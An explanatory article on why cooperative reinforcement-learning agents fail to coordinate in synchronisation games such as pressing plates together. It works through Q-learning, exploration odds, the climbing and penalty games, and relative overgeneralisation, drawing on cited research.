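# Coordination failures in multi-agent reinforcement learning when two agents must act at the same moment

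## What is a synchronisation game, and what counts as solving it?

In a synchronisation game, all agents receive the same reward, and the best outcome requires each of them to take a particular action at the same time step. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of several programs that learn by trial and error in one environment, use small synchronisation games to find out why learners fail to coordinate. *Multi-Agent Synchronization Tasks* (Fernandez et al., 2024) gives the example of two people moving a heavy piece of furniture. The furniture moves if both lift together, and nothing happens if neither lifts. If only one lifts, that person may get hurt and the furniture may break.

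People can act at the same moment by counting to three, but the agents in the games below cannot talk. Each also commits to its action before it sees what the other has done. Much of the difficulty comes from this second condition, because an agent that could watch its partner move first would only have to respond.

A game with two agents and two actions each has only four possible outcomes. Anyone choosing both agents' moves could solve it easily, but pairs of learning agents often fail. Synchronisation is also a problem in larger settings, and *Concurrent Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines* (Trapasso and Jonsson, 2025) still describes it as a significant challenge when agents must act concurrently towards a shared objective. The small games are also relevant to whether an agent has to predict its partner to coordinate with it, since some learners succeed without predicting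 anything.

### How the agents learn

An agent in reinforcement learning picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its later choices towards the actions that have paid more. One common way to do this is to keep a Q-value for each action, a running estimate of the reward that follows from it. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied two-agent games with a one-step update rule:

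Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [r − Q(a)]

Here a is the action, r is the reward it just produced, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each new reward moves the estimate. Suppose α = 0.1 and an action's Q-value starts at 0. A reward of 10 raises the estimate to 1, and a second reward of 10 raises it to 1.9. If the next reward is −2, the estimate drops to 1.51, and the rule keeps no record of why the reward changed.

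The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions. If it always took the action with the highest Q-value, it might never try a better one, so most learners explore. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent picks at random with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. The random pick is usually made from all the actions, including the one with the highest Q-value, so with two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent plays the action with the lower Q-value on 5% of steps.

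The reward depends on the joint action, which is the combination of actions that both agents take at one time step. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reserves "cooperative" for problems in which all agents receive one joint reward, and every game here is cooperative in that sense. A joint action is an equilibrium if no agent gains by changing its own action alone, but it may not be the best joint action. Suppose the reward is 10 if both agents choose A, 3 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria, even though B gives a lower reward, because an agent that switches from B to A alone reduces the reward from 3 to 0.

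Claus and Boutilier distinguished two kinds of learner, and the distinction is still used. An independent learner keeps Q-values only for its own actions and treats its partner as part of the environment. A joint-action learner observes its partner's action after each step and keeps a Q-value for every joint action. It also holds beliefs about what its partner will do next, which it can form by counting the partner's past actions.

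Suppose a pair of agents earns 10 for picking different plates and 0 for picking the same one, and the partner has picked plate 1 on 70% of steps. An independent learner's Q-values drift towards the average rewards, 3 for plate 1 and 7 for plate 2. A joint-action learner stores the four payoffs separately (0, 10, 10, 0) and weights them by its belief that the partner picks plate 1 with probability 0.7, which also gives 3 and 7. As Claus and Boutilier observed, the two kinds of learner choose actions using more or less the same numbers. If the partner changes its habits, the joint-action learner's payoffs are still correct and it only needs to update its belief, whereas the independent learner must relearn its Q-values because they combine the payoffs with the partner's old behaviour.

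Using this extra knowledge can take much more memory. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, calculate that seven agents with six actions each need 42 Q-values per state in total if they all learn independently, while a learner that tracks joint actions needs 6⁷, or 279,936. For two agents with two actions each, both counts are four, so memory is not an obstacle in the games here, but the need to observe the partner's action may be. Matignon and colleagues, who work on robots, chose to study independent learners because a robot often cannot reliably recognise what its team-mates are doing.

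The general formal model for all such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities that a joint action leads from one state to another, a shared reward function, and private observations that each agent must base its choices on. It is still the standard form, and *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that finding the best policies in a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete with as few as two agents, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

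That theorem concerns the worst case, and it does not explain failures in a game with four outcomes. A single controller choosing for both agents would face an ordinary one-agent problem with four actions, one or two of which give a reward of 10. These games become difficult when two separate learners each control half of the joint action.

### Two plates, three games

The running example has two agents, two pressure plates, and a reward of 10 when both plates are pressed at once. It has three versions, each designed around a different obstacle.

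In CHOICE, each agent picks plate 1 or plate 2. The pair gets 10 if the plates differ and 0 if they coincide.

| CHOICE | Partner picks plate 1 | Partner picks plate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks plate 1** | 0 | 10 |
| **Agent picks plate 2** | 10 | 0 |

Both cells that hold a 10 are equilibria, and they are equally good. CHOICE is hard because the payoffs give neither agent a reason to prefer one plate. Amato points out that agents can hold the optimal Q-values and still miss the optimal joint action, because either plate can be worth 10, depending on what the partner takes, and an agent cannot tell from its own values which plate the partner is about to take.

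Claus and Boutilier ran the same game with different labels, giving a reward of 10 for matching actions and 0 for mismatched ones. Renaming one agent's plates makes the two reward tables identical. Over 100 trials, their independent learners settled on each of the two equilibria about half the time, depending on chance events in the early steps.

In TIMING, the rules give each agent its own plate, so the question of who goes where disappears. Each agent presses or waits.

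| TIMING | Partner presses | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent presses** | 10 | −2 |
| **Agent waits** | −2 | 0 |

This game also has two equilibria, one where both agents press and one where both wait. In each, an agent that switches alone lowers the pair's reward, from 10 to −2 if both were pressing and from 0 to −2 if both were waiting. The other two joint actions are not equilibria, because when only one agent presses, the pair would gain 2 if that agent stopped and 12 if the other joined in.

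The hard part of TIMING is getting from the bad equilibrium, where both agents wait, to the good one, where both press. Two waiting agents can improve only if both change at the same step. If only one presses, the pair loses 2, which counts as evidence against pressing. Fernandez and colleagues use the same two rewards in a larger game, in which predators on a 10-by-10 grid earn 10 when enough of them choose "capture" beside a prey at the same step and lose 2 when too few do. Their formal definition of a synchronisation task requires that a joint attempt be better than doing nothing and a failed attempt worse. They also treat communication as essential to such tasks, but the smallest case, TIMING, does not require it, because two agents that always press earn 10 every time without exchanging messages.

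In TRAVEL, each agent starts some steps away from its own plate, and on each step it moves or stays. The pair receives a reward of 10 when both agents stand on their plates on the same step, and 0 on every earlier step, including those when only one agent is on its plate.

The one-step rule no longer suffices here, because the moves that matter come well before the reward. Learners in such games use the full Q-learning rule:

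Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The Q-value now belongs to an action a in a situation s. The rule values the action at its immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value available in the next situation s′, where γ is a discount factor. If γ = 0.9 and the moves earn no immediate reward, a move that leads to a position worth 10 is worth 9, and the move before it is worth 8.1. Over repeated visits, the reward spreads back along the path to the start.

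An agent has to receive a reward once before the update rule can spread it to other Q-values. If all Q-values start at 0 and every reward so far has been 0, the rule adds 0 to 0 and the agent learns nothing, however close it came to a reward. An agent that reaches its plate early could stay there, but nothing it has learned so far favours staying over leaving. This makes TRAVEL hard in a way that the other two versions are not.

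Research environments often require agents to synchronise their actions. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes rendezvous tasks for two and for ten agents, in which all the agents must be at one location at the same time before they go on to separate goals. The puzzles in *Laser Learning Environment* (Molinghen, Avalos and colleagues, 2024) require specific sequences of joint actions and give no intermediate reward for them.

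In *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Omidshafiei et al., 2017), agents chase moving targets on a grid. Each agent has its own target, and the team scores only if all agents capture their targets simultaneously. With three agents on a 4-by-4 grid, only 0.02% of the joint states carry any reward, because each agent must be on one particular square out of sixteen, and 1/16 × 1/16 × 1/16 is 1 in 4,096.

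A game can have pressure plates without being a synchronisation game. Agents Lab's *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* describes PressurePlate, in which each agent has a plate that only it can activate, by standing on it. An agent stays behind on its plate to keep a doorway open while the rest of the group walks through. The agents have to divide the work and act in the right order, but no two of them need to arrive at the same instant.

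### Why conflicting interests cannot be the cause

Each cell in the two tables holds one number because both agents receive the same reward. An action that serves one agent's interest therefore also serves the other's, which is how Matignon and colleagues characterise fully cooperative games. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by betraying the other, so two players who understand the game perfectly may still both end up worse off. A shared reward rules this out, because neither agent can gain by leaving a joint action that has the highest reward. The best outcome is therefore always an equilibrium. The agents have no use for threats or deception and don't need to trust each other's good will.

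When a pair fails at one of these games, the cause must lie in what the agents know, how they explore or how they learn. Sharing the reward also makes it harder for an agent to judge its own actions. In TIMING, an agent that waits receives −2 whenever its partner presses, and an independent learner attributes that loss to waiting, although the partner's press contributed just as much. Matignon and colleagues note that in fully cooperative games an agent's reward often depends only weakly on its own actions compared with those of the other agents.

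### Four things called success

Researchers use "learned to coordinate" to describe quite different results. At least four need to be distinguished, because a pair of agents can achieve one but not the next.

The weakest criterion for solving the game is that the pair finds the right joint action once. In TIMING this is trivial, because two agents that choose at random press together on a quarter of all steps. In TRAVEL it may take most of the training time, and until it happens the pair has no success to learn from.

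Two agents can find the right joint action and still fail to keep choosing it. In the target-chasing game of Omidshafiei and colleagues, a pair of ordinary independent learners began to coordinate on a 5-by-5 grid but then became unstable, and on 6-by-6 and 7-by-7 grids they failed to learn at all. When one agent strayed from the right action, its partner got no reward for choosing correctly and began to stray too. The game is also hard because targets are hidden on about 30% of steps and moves sometimes don't go as intended. But learners that gave less weight to lower-than-expected rewards did well on all these grids under the same conditions, so the failures came largely from how the ordinary learners reacted to each other.

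Measured reliability also depends on whether the agents are still exploring. If two agents in TIMING have both learned to press but still explore with ε = 0.1, each presses on 95% of steps. They therefore press together on about 90% of steps, and their average reward is about 8.8 instead of 10. With exploration switched off, the same pair scores 10 every time. A reported success rate of 90% can thus come from a pair that has fully learned the game or from one with a real fault, and only a test without exploration can distinguish them.

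Two agents can also coordinate reliably on a poor outcome. In TIMING, agents that always wait are in equilibrium but receive no reward. Claus and Boutilier argue that if exploration fades in the right way, both independent and joint-action learners will come to play some equilibrium with a probability that approaches 1, and permanent waiting satisfies that guarantee. They also remark that earlier experiments had shown agents converging without considering whether the end point was optimal, or even an equilibrium. Matignon and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting a game as solved only when the agents reach an equilibrium that no other joint policy beats. This standard adds nothing in CHOICE, where both equilibria give a reward of 10, but in TIMING the whole difficulty is reaching an equilibrium that meets it.

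The most demanding sense of success is coordination with a new partner. Two pairs of agents can each master CHOICE in opposite ways. In one pair, the first agent always takes plate 1 and the second takes plate 2; in the other pair, it is the reverse. Both pairs earn the maximum on every step. But if the first agent of one pair plays with the second agent of the other, both go to the same plate and earn 0 on every step for as long as they keep to what they learned. Each agent has learned a convention, an arbitrary but stable way of coordinating that works only within its own pair.

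Claus and Boutilier made this distinction early on, separating repeated play with the same agents, which they studied, from repeated play with partners drawn at random from a large population. More recent work treats first-time cooperation as a goal in its own right, called zero-shot coordination, and *ColorGrid* (2025) cites several efforts to achieve it with other agents and with humans. Changing partners hurts performance more in some games than in others. In TIMING, two strangers who have both learned to press will press together at their first meeting, because there is only one good joint action to learn.

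## How often do two exploring agents arrive at the same moment by chance?

Two agents cannot learn that a joint action is rewarded until they happen to take it, which takes much longer than it takes one agent to happen to take a single action. If we ignore penalties for now and assume that each agent independently presses its plate with probability p on every step, both press on the same step with probability p². An event with probability q per step takes 1/q steps on average to happen for the first time. At p = 0.05, one agent therefore waits 20 steps on average for its own first press, and the pair waits 400 for its first joint press.

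A 5% rate is ordinary, since an agent that prefers waiting still presses that often when ε = 0.1. The average wait for a joint press is 400 steps, but the chance of having none by then is 0.9975⁴⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a pair needs roughly 1,200 steps to have a 95% chance of at least one. Over those 400 steps, the two agents also make about 38 lone attempts, in which one presses while the other waits, and in TIMING the pair receives a penalty of 2 for each. Every further agent whose press is needed multiplies the average wait by 20, so three agents would need 8,000 steps on average.

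The wait is long because the agents explore independently. Suppose both can read a shared clock, and each tries pressing only on every tenth step, with probability 0.5. Each still presses on 5% of all steps, but they now press together on a quarter of the tenth steps, so their first joint press comes after 40 steps on average. Someone must also give both agents the same rule for using the clock. If one agent tried only on steps 10, 20 and 30 and the other only on steps 11, 21 and 31, they would never press together.

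### Holding a plate

In TRAVEL, the odds depend mostly on whether an agent that arrives early stays where it is. Suppose each agent reaches its plate once in an episode of T steps, with every step equally likely. If both agents stay on their plates after arriving, the pair succeeds in every episode, as soon as the later one arrives. If each agent steps off immediately, the pair succeeds only when both arrive on the same step. Whichever step one agent arrives on, the other has a 1/T chance of arriving on it too, which is 2% when T = 50.

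If each agent stays on its plate for five steps, the two visits overlap in about 17% of episodes, which is between the rates for no holding and full holding. An earlier deadline lowers the success rate with or without holding. If the episode ends at step 25 while arrival times still spread over 50 steps, the pair succeeds 25% of the time with full holding and 1% of the time without holding.

Adding a "stay" action is not enough to keep an untrained agent on its plate. Before the first reward, an agent that picks at random among four moves and "stay" remains there for only 1.25 steps on average, counting the step on which it arrives. Longer stays at this stage have to come from the rules of the environment or from some extra reward.

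*Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* teaches agents to wait for each other by training each one alone. In its rendezvous tasks, agents move on a 10-by-10 grid and have a "don't move" action. At each step an agent in training spends at the meeting point, it has a 0.3 probability of receiving a simulated signal that everyone else has arrived. An agent that stays put therefore gets the signal in about three steps, without needing the others to be there by chance, and can learn to go to the meeting point and stay. When the trained agents are put together, the early ones wait until the last one arrives.

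With ten agents, this method quickly produced successful teams, while ordinary independent learners and independent learners that chose among ready-made subtasks both failed within the allowed training. With two agents, the learners with ready-made subtasks did slightly better than this method. The trained agents also confirm with each other that everyone has arrived, so they do communicate. The method also relies on agents being able to wait. An agent trained to expect its partner after a short wait would have learned nothing useful for a game in which it could not wait.

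Agents that cannot hold can sometimes coordinate by watching each other instead. An agent can hover one step from its own plate and step onto it when the partner is also one step away from its plate. This does not help in TIMING, where an agent sees the partner's press only after the step is over. A shared clock can also replace holding, because a pair that once succeeded on step 12 can learn to arrive on step 12 again.

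Seeing the partner or having a clock doesn't bring the first success sooner for a learner whose Q-values are all 0, because it hasn't yet learned to use the information. Either one also gives it more to learn. On a 6-by-6 grid, an agent that knows only its own position has 36 states to distinguish. Adding the partner's position raises that to 1,296, and adding a 50-step clock instead raises it to 1,800.

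### Arriving together without seeing each other

Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested Q-learning on a game very similar to TRAVEL. Two agents on a small grid must occupy their assigned targets at the same time. Each agent observes its own position but not its partner's. The pair receives a reward of −1 on every step except the one on which both stand on their targets, which gives 10 and ends the episode. Success on step n therefore gives a total of 11 − n, and an episode that reaches the 50-step limit without success gives −50.

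The penalty for each step may make the search easier than in TRAVEL. If Q-values start at 0, the value of every move an agent tries soon falls below 0, so the moves it has tried least have the highest values and it keeps going to new places. In TRAVEL, all values stay at 0, so they don't lead the agent to new places. Sintes and colleagues also started their learners with fully random movement (ε = 1) and lowered ε to 0.05 over the first fifth of training.

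The agents can move up, down, left or right, but have no action for staying in place. Under the movement rules in the paper's appendix, an agent that moves into a wall or the edge of the grid stays where it is, so it can wait on a target next to a wall or edge by moving against it. On a target in the open, an agent has to take one step to leave and at least one more to return. Two agents that keep stepping off and on succeed when the later one arrives if they arrived an even number of steps apart. If the number was odd, they keep missing each other until a wall or edge blocks one of them for a step.

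In most of the experiments, a wall with a single corridor through it divides the grid. In the "transition-independent" setting, the agents can occupy the same square, and only the shared reward connects them. In the coupled setting, they block each other when they come too close, so they cannot go through the corridor at the same time.

The study is mainly about delay. One agent has none and the other has a delay of three steps, which can take two forms. Under observation delay, the agent's moves take effect at once, but it sees where it was three steps ago. Under action delay, it sees where it is now, but each move it chooses happens three steps later. Sintes and colleagues proved that the two forms allow the same joint behaviour. In both, an agent chooses its move for step t knowing its observations up to step t − 3 and its own moves up to step t − 1. The best achievable reward is therefore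 the same if the agent with delayed actions can choose its first three moves in advance.

This means a delay need not ruin the timing of an agent that must arrive at an exact moment. If no partner can block it, the agent can work out its position from the last one it saw and the three moves made since then or still to come. But it has to learn over 2,304 situations instead of 36, because each of the 36 positions can be combined with any of 4³ sequences of moves.

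The best behaviour is the same under action delay and observation delay, but agents using standard Q-learning learn it less easily under action delay. The algorithm credits each reward to the move the agent has just chosen, although a move chosen three steps earlier produced it. When the learner waited until each choice took effect before updating its value, it learned as well as under observation delay. In another test, the rewards were delayed too. A learner that stopped at the end of the episode never processed the last three rewards and performed badly. Those are about the worst rewards to lose in a synchronisation game, since the only positive reward comes on the final step.

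With the storage fix, observation delay and action delay gave matching learning curves in the transition-independent setting. When the agents could block each other, learning was noisier and ended worse under observation delay than under action delay. An agent's own moves no longer determine its position in that case, so the short memory that sufficed before lacks information the agent needs. According to the paper, a different coupled game might reverse the order.

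A further test used an open 7-by-7 grid without collisions. The pair reached an average return of −1, which corresponds to arriving on step 12, both under observation delay and under action delay with the first moves chosen in advance. When the agent with delayed actions instead had to stand still for its first three steps, the return was −4, which corresponds to arriving on step 15. Its undelayed partner then had to take three extra steps too. Because a detour on a grid adds an even number of steps, an agent with a twelve-move route can arrive exactly three steps later only by pushing against an edge at least once.

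These agents learned to arrive together without a partner model (an estimate of what the partner will do next). They didn't need one because the start of each episode works as a shared clock. If both agents start from the same places each time and their moves never fail, a route of a given length always ends on the same step, so each agent only has to learn a route of the right length. The result is much weaker evidence about games in which the partner's arrival time varies. The published curves track average return, so they don't show how long the first joint arrival took.

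### When the steps before success earn nothing

Earlier work had identified the search as a problem in its own right. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) introduced its method with a game in which two randomly placed agents must arrive at a goal simultaneously. The game was an illustration, and the experiments used larger games. The agents wander for a long time before they succeed, and success is so rare that it seems wasteful for each agent to learn only from its own path. If each also learns from the other's path, both can learn two ways to the goal from one success.

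Their learner is an actor-critic, which adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly and estimates how good each situation is to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Each agent learns from its own experience and from the other agents'. Another agent's step gets more weight the more likely the learning agent would have been to take the same action.

In one test game, the predators earned a reward only when at least two of the three were next to a moving prey at the same time. Independent learners finished with an average return of −0.04, compared with 1.93 for agents that shared experience. MADDPG, an older method whose learner uses all agents' observations and actions during training, reached 2.04, so sharing experience was not the only way to solve the game.

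Christianos and colleagues think sharing experience helps partly because it keeps the agents at a similar level. Independent learners often improved at different rates, and a predator that has learned to approach the prey gains nothing while its partners still wander. But the method assumes that one agent's experience is useful to another. In TRAVEL, a path to plate 1 helps an agent bound for plate 2 only if that agent perceives its position relative to its own plate. Agents also can't learn from shared successes until at least one of them has succeeded.

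In the Laser Learning Environment (2024), Molinghen and colleagues made the unrewarded part much longer. On its hardest standard map, four coloured agents must get past lasers to the exits. An agent can block a beam of its own colour with its body and use the "stay" action to keep it blocked while others cross. Walking into a beam of another colour kills the agent and ends the episode. The team earns nothing for blocking or crossing a laser. It earns 1 for each of four gems, 1 for each agent that reaches an exit and 1 more when all have, for a total of 9.

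The best policy that any of three standard algorithms learned scored 6. Under it, two agents blocked lasers for each other, collected gems and left, while the other two remained stuck behind the beams. The agents could hold a beam, as the escaping pair did, and in a smaller test one agent kept blocking until its partner was clear. But they never found the longer sequence that lets everyone through. Adding a curiosity bonus, which rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar situations, gave about the same average performance, although three of the four agents very occasionally got out.

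Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) examined why in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*. They define a bottleneck as a smallest set of transitions that every route from start to goal must pass through. A bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its transitions earns more than the usual reward, typically 0. Two methods designed to discover useful subgoals did no better than a standard algorithm on the laser map. Both completed the task once the bottlenecks carried rewards, which suggests that they need a reward to recognise a subgoal.

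In a second experiment, on a smaller map, the team received an extra reward the first time each agent crossed each laser. This reward was designed not to change which policy was best, and the agents learned a good policy much faster with it. When the extra reward was delayed by one to four steps, the policies got worse as the delay grew, although the number of rewards was unchanged.

They also showed that the share of moves that earn a reward is a poor measure of difficulty. When they removed up to four unrewarded moves from a map where 3 of 101 possible moves were rewarded, the rewarded share rose slightly, but random explorers reached the exit less often. Similarly, holding in TRAVEL adds no rewarded positions, but it raises the chance of success from 2% to 100% in the 50-step example.

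### Bonuses for exploring and for near misses

Giving each agent its own exploration bonus is a poor remedy because the agents need to find the right combination of positions. On a 6-by-6 grid, an agent soon visits all 36 squares, including its own plate, and a bonus for new squares then fades. By then, the pair may have tried only a fraction of the 1,296 joint positions, only one of which earns the reward.

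Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, studied tasks that give no reward unless a minimum number of agents coordinate. They point out that agents with individual exploration bonuses often search the same regions because they ignore what the others have covered. Their bonus uses a memory of the team's joint observations. It compares an agent's current observation with its previous one, which represents what the agent would have observed if it had stood still while its team-mates moved. As they describe it, the bonus is larger when the current observation fits the team's behaviour better. However, their printed algorithm reverses the sign of the difference, so the bonus is larger when the current observation is rarer than the previous one. Agents with this bonus received considerably more task reward than agents with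 an individual one, and combining the two bonuses increased the reward further.

Exploration bonuses can also pull agents away from the task. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents that had to pass through a narrow corridor from opposite sides. Adding a novelty bonus to the task reward worked well with a weight of 0.1, but weights of 0.02 and 1 both gave worse results. The paper's method removes this sensitive weight by comparing an action's benefit to the task with the amount by which novelty exceeds a changing budget, and using the smaller of the two to guide learning. But the corridor task rewards agents at every step according to their distance from their goals, so the experiment concerns a misleading reward more than a missing one.

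Some learners explore well without an added exploration bonus. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) gave agents a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere, and attributes its method's strong results partly to exploration that emerged during learning. Its goals, such as winning a simulated battle, did not require two agents to arrive on the same step.

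Another approach is to give partial credit for near misses. In plain TRAVEL without holding, agents that arrive one step apart get the same 0 as agents that arrive 40 steps apart. In *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Su and Aouf (2026) trained two simulated drones with a team reward that subtracts c × ΔT/T, where ΔT is the number of steps between the two arrivals, T is the episode length and c sets the size of the penalty. With c = 10 and T = 50, a 25-step gap lowers the reward by 5 and a 5-step gap lowers it by 1, so the pair can improve gradually. The penalty helps only once both drones can reach their goals, so the reward also includes a term for the progress of whichever drone is further behind.

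The drones do not communicate, and each flies on its own sensor readings. In a training maze, both reached their goals in 80% of test episodes, against 55% and 50% for two standard methods. In an unseen maze, they did so in 75% of episodes, against 30% and 45% for the same two methods. Each figure comes from only 20 episodes, and an episode counted as a success if both drones arrived before the time limit, however far apart their arrivals were. Su and Aouf list the arrival gap among their measures, but their results tables do not report it. Their full system also included demonstrations, a rule that steers a stuck drone elsewhere and a specialised network. They tested removing each of these but never removed the gap penalty on its own, so its contribution is unknown.

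## Why do agents learn to avoid the action that needs both of them?

Two agents in TIMING may not learn to press even if they sometimes press together by chance. As long as lone attempts greatly outnumber joint presses, an agent that judges pressing by its average reward may learn to wait, because each lone attempt lowers the pair's reward by 2.

The better action depends on how often the partner presses. If the partner presses with probability q, pressing earns 10 with probability q and −2 otherwise, an average of 12q − 2. Waiting earns −2 when the partner presses and 0 when it doesn't, an average of −2q. Pressing is better when 12q − 2 > −2q, which means q > 1/7, or about 14%.

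A partner that prefers waiting and explores with ε = 0.1 presses on only 5% of steps. Against this partner, pressing is worth −1.4 and waiting −0.1, so the agent waits too. The partner faces the same choice and keeps waiting. Predicting the partner correctly does not help, because a joint-action learner that expects a press 5% of the time calculates the same values.

More exploration helps. A waiting agent presses on ε/2 of all steps, so its partner does better by pressing once ε exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. If both agents start by choosing at random, q is 1/2, and the expected reward is 4 for pressing and −1 for waiting. Two agents that explore like this for long enough will learn to press and can keep pressing as their exploration fades. In TIMING, agents get stuck waiting if they begin by waiting or stop exploring too soon.

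Slow learners also have more trouble than fast ones in overcoming this avoidance. After a long run of lone attempts, an agent's Q-value for pressing is close to −2. With a learning rate of 0.2, a single joint press raises it to 0.4, which is more than waiting can be worth. Both agents receive the reward of 10, so both switch at once and will probably press together again on the next step. With a learning rate of 0.01, a joint press raises the value only to −1.88, still far below the value of waiting, so both agents keep waiting.

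For a penalty of size p, the threshold is p/(10 + 2p). It is 0 when there is no penalty, 1/4 when p is 5, and close to 1/2 when p is very large. Because the threshold never reaches 1/2, pressing looks better against a partner that presses on half of all steps, however large the penalty.

With more actions to choose from, a random partner picks the right one less often. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with three actions, where the reward is 3 if both agents choose A and −6 if only one does. Choosing A is worthwhile only if the partner chooses it more than 2/5 of the time, but a random partner does so only 1/3 of the time, so the agents learn to avoid A from the start, even with full exploration.

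### The climbing game

In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, agents can move through several joint actions and still miss the best one. Each agent has three actions, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the pair of actions they choose.

| Climbing game | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent picks B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
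| **Agent picks C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when both choose A. But Matignon and colleagues calculate that the agent's actions A, B and C average −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 against a partner that chooses at random, so A looks worst to the agent and C looks best. The table is not symmetric, so the partner's averages are different (−6.33, −7.67 and 3.67), but C looks best to the partner too.

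Both agents therefore begin by choosing C, which earns 5. This is not an equilibrium, because the agent can raise the reward to 6 by switching to B while its partner stays with C. The partner can then raise the reward to 7 by switching to B as well. Both agents stay at B, because an agent that tries A alone now gets −30. The agent would prefer A to B only if its partner chose A on more than 47% of steps and B on the rest.

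Claus and Boutilier observed this path in a simulation of 2,500 plays. Moves along it can be slow because each requires one agent to discover a better reply while the other keeps playing the same action. The agents must also explore less over time to settle, which makes later discoveries rarer.

Joint-action learners also adapt slowly when a partner changes its action, because they base their beliefs on everything they have seen. Suppose the agent chooses C 1,000 times and then switches to B. Its partner will prefer B only if it believes that the agent chooses B more than 5/6 of the time, so it must see B over 5,000 times before it follows. Claus and Boutilier report that basing beliefs only on recent plays worked better in their first experiments.

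Matignon and colleagues later ran the game 500 times with independent Q-learners, using the exploration schedule that gave the best results. Only 16% of the runs ended with both agents preferring A.

### What a larger penalty does

Claus and Boutilier used a second game to vary the penalty for failing to coordinate. In the penalty game, the pair earns 10 if both agents choose A or both choose C, and 2 if both choose B. If one chooses A and the other C, the reward is k, which is zero or negative. All other combinations earn 0.

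Against a random partner, A and C each average (10 + k)/3, while B averages 2/3. B therefore looks best once k is below −8. With k = −100, A and C both average −30.

Claus and Boutilier simulated joint-action learners with k from 0 to −100. The pair reached one of the two best outcomes less often as the penalty grew, and independent learners followed the same general pattern. With k = −100, Claus and Boutilier considered it virtually certain that agents would settle on B.

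Matignon and colleagues got a very different result for the same penalty. Their independent Q-learners reached a best outcome in 97% of runs. The exploration schedule probably accounts for much of the difference. In both studies, agents chose actions with higher Q-values more often, and a "temperature" setting controlled how much more often. At a high temperature, the choices are nearly random. As the temperature falls, agents increasingly choose the action with the highest Q-value.

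In one set of tests, Matignon and colleagues started the temperature at 5,000 and let the agents play 3,000 times. When the temperature fell by 10% after each play, no run reached a best outcome. The success rate was 62% when it fell by 1% per play, 97% at 0.3% and 73% at 0.2%. At 10%, the temperature drops below 1 after about 80 plays, which leaves little time to explore. At 0.2%, it is still about 12 when the run ends, so the agents may not have settled. Claus and Boutilier's simulations used falls of 10% and 1%.

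Slow cooling probably helps because it gives a chance imbalance time to grow. If the partner happens to choose A more often than C, the agent gets a higher average reward from A than from C and chooses A more often, which makes A more attractive to the partner. A large penalty strengthens this effect because it widens the gap in average reward between A and C. But the right schedule depends on the game, and Matignon and colleagues found theirs by trial and error.

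### Three names for related problems

Researchers use three overlapping terms for these failures. The broadest is "action shadowing", which Fulda and Ventura define in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*. An individual action shadows a joint action if it is currently the agent's best choice, even though every joint action that includes it gives a lower reward than the shadowed one. In TIMING, when the partner mostly waits, waiting shadows the joint press, because waiting never earns more than 0 and the joint press earns 10.

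Fulda and Ventura trace the problem to Q-values that combine the rewards of several joint actions into one number. They list learning a value for each joint action as one remedy, but this is not enough by itself. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners did this and still settled on poor outcomes, because they weighted the payoffs by their beliefs about the partner, which again produced a misleading average.

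"Relative overgeneralisation" is narrower. It means preferring an action that does fairly well against many partner actions to one that does best against the right partner action. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, trace the idea to research on cooperative coevolution, in which a program evolves separate parts of a solution and judges each by how well it works with the others. They give an example with no negative rewards:

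| Wei and Luke's game | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent picks B** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| **Agent picks C** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

When its partner acts at random, an agent earns an average of 3.33 from action A, 3.67 from B and 4.33 from C, so agents tend to settle on C and earn 7 instead of 10. Penalties make this kind of failure more likely, but it can also happen without them when the second-best outcome has good outcomes around it and the best one does not.

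Wei and Luke say that relative overgeneralisation requires at least three actions per agent. That is correct if the partner chooses at random. With such a partner in TIMING, which has only two actions, pressing is worth 5 more than waiting, whatever the penalty. The trap arises only if the partner already prefers to wait. Other authors use the term more loosely, and *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to agents that adapt too cautiously to a partner's noisy or misaligned behaviour. The trap in TIMING fits that wider use.

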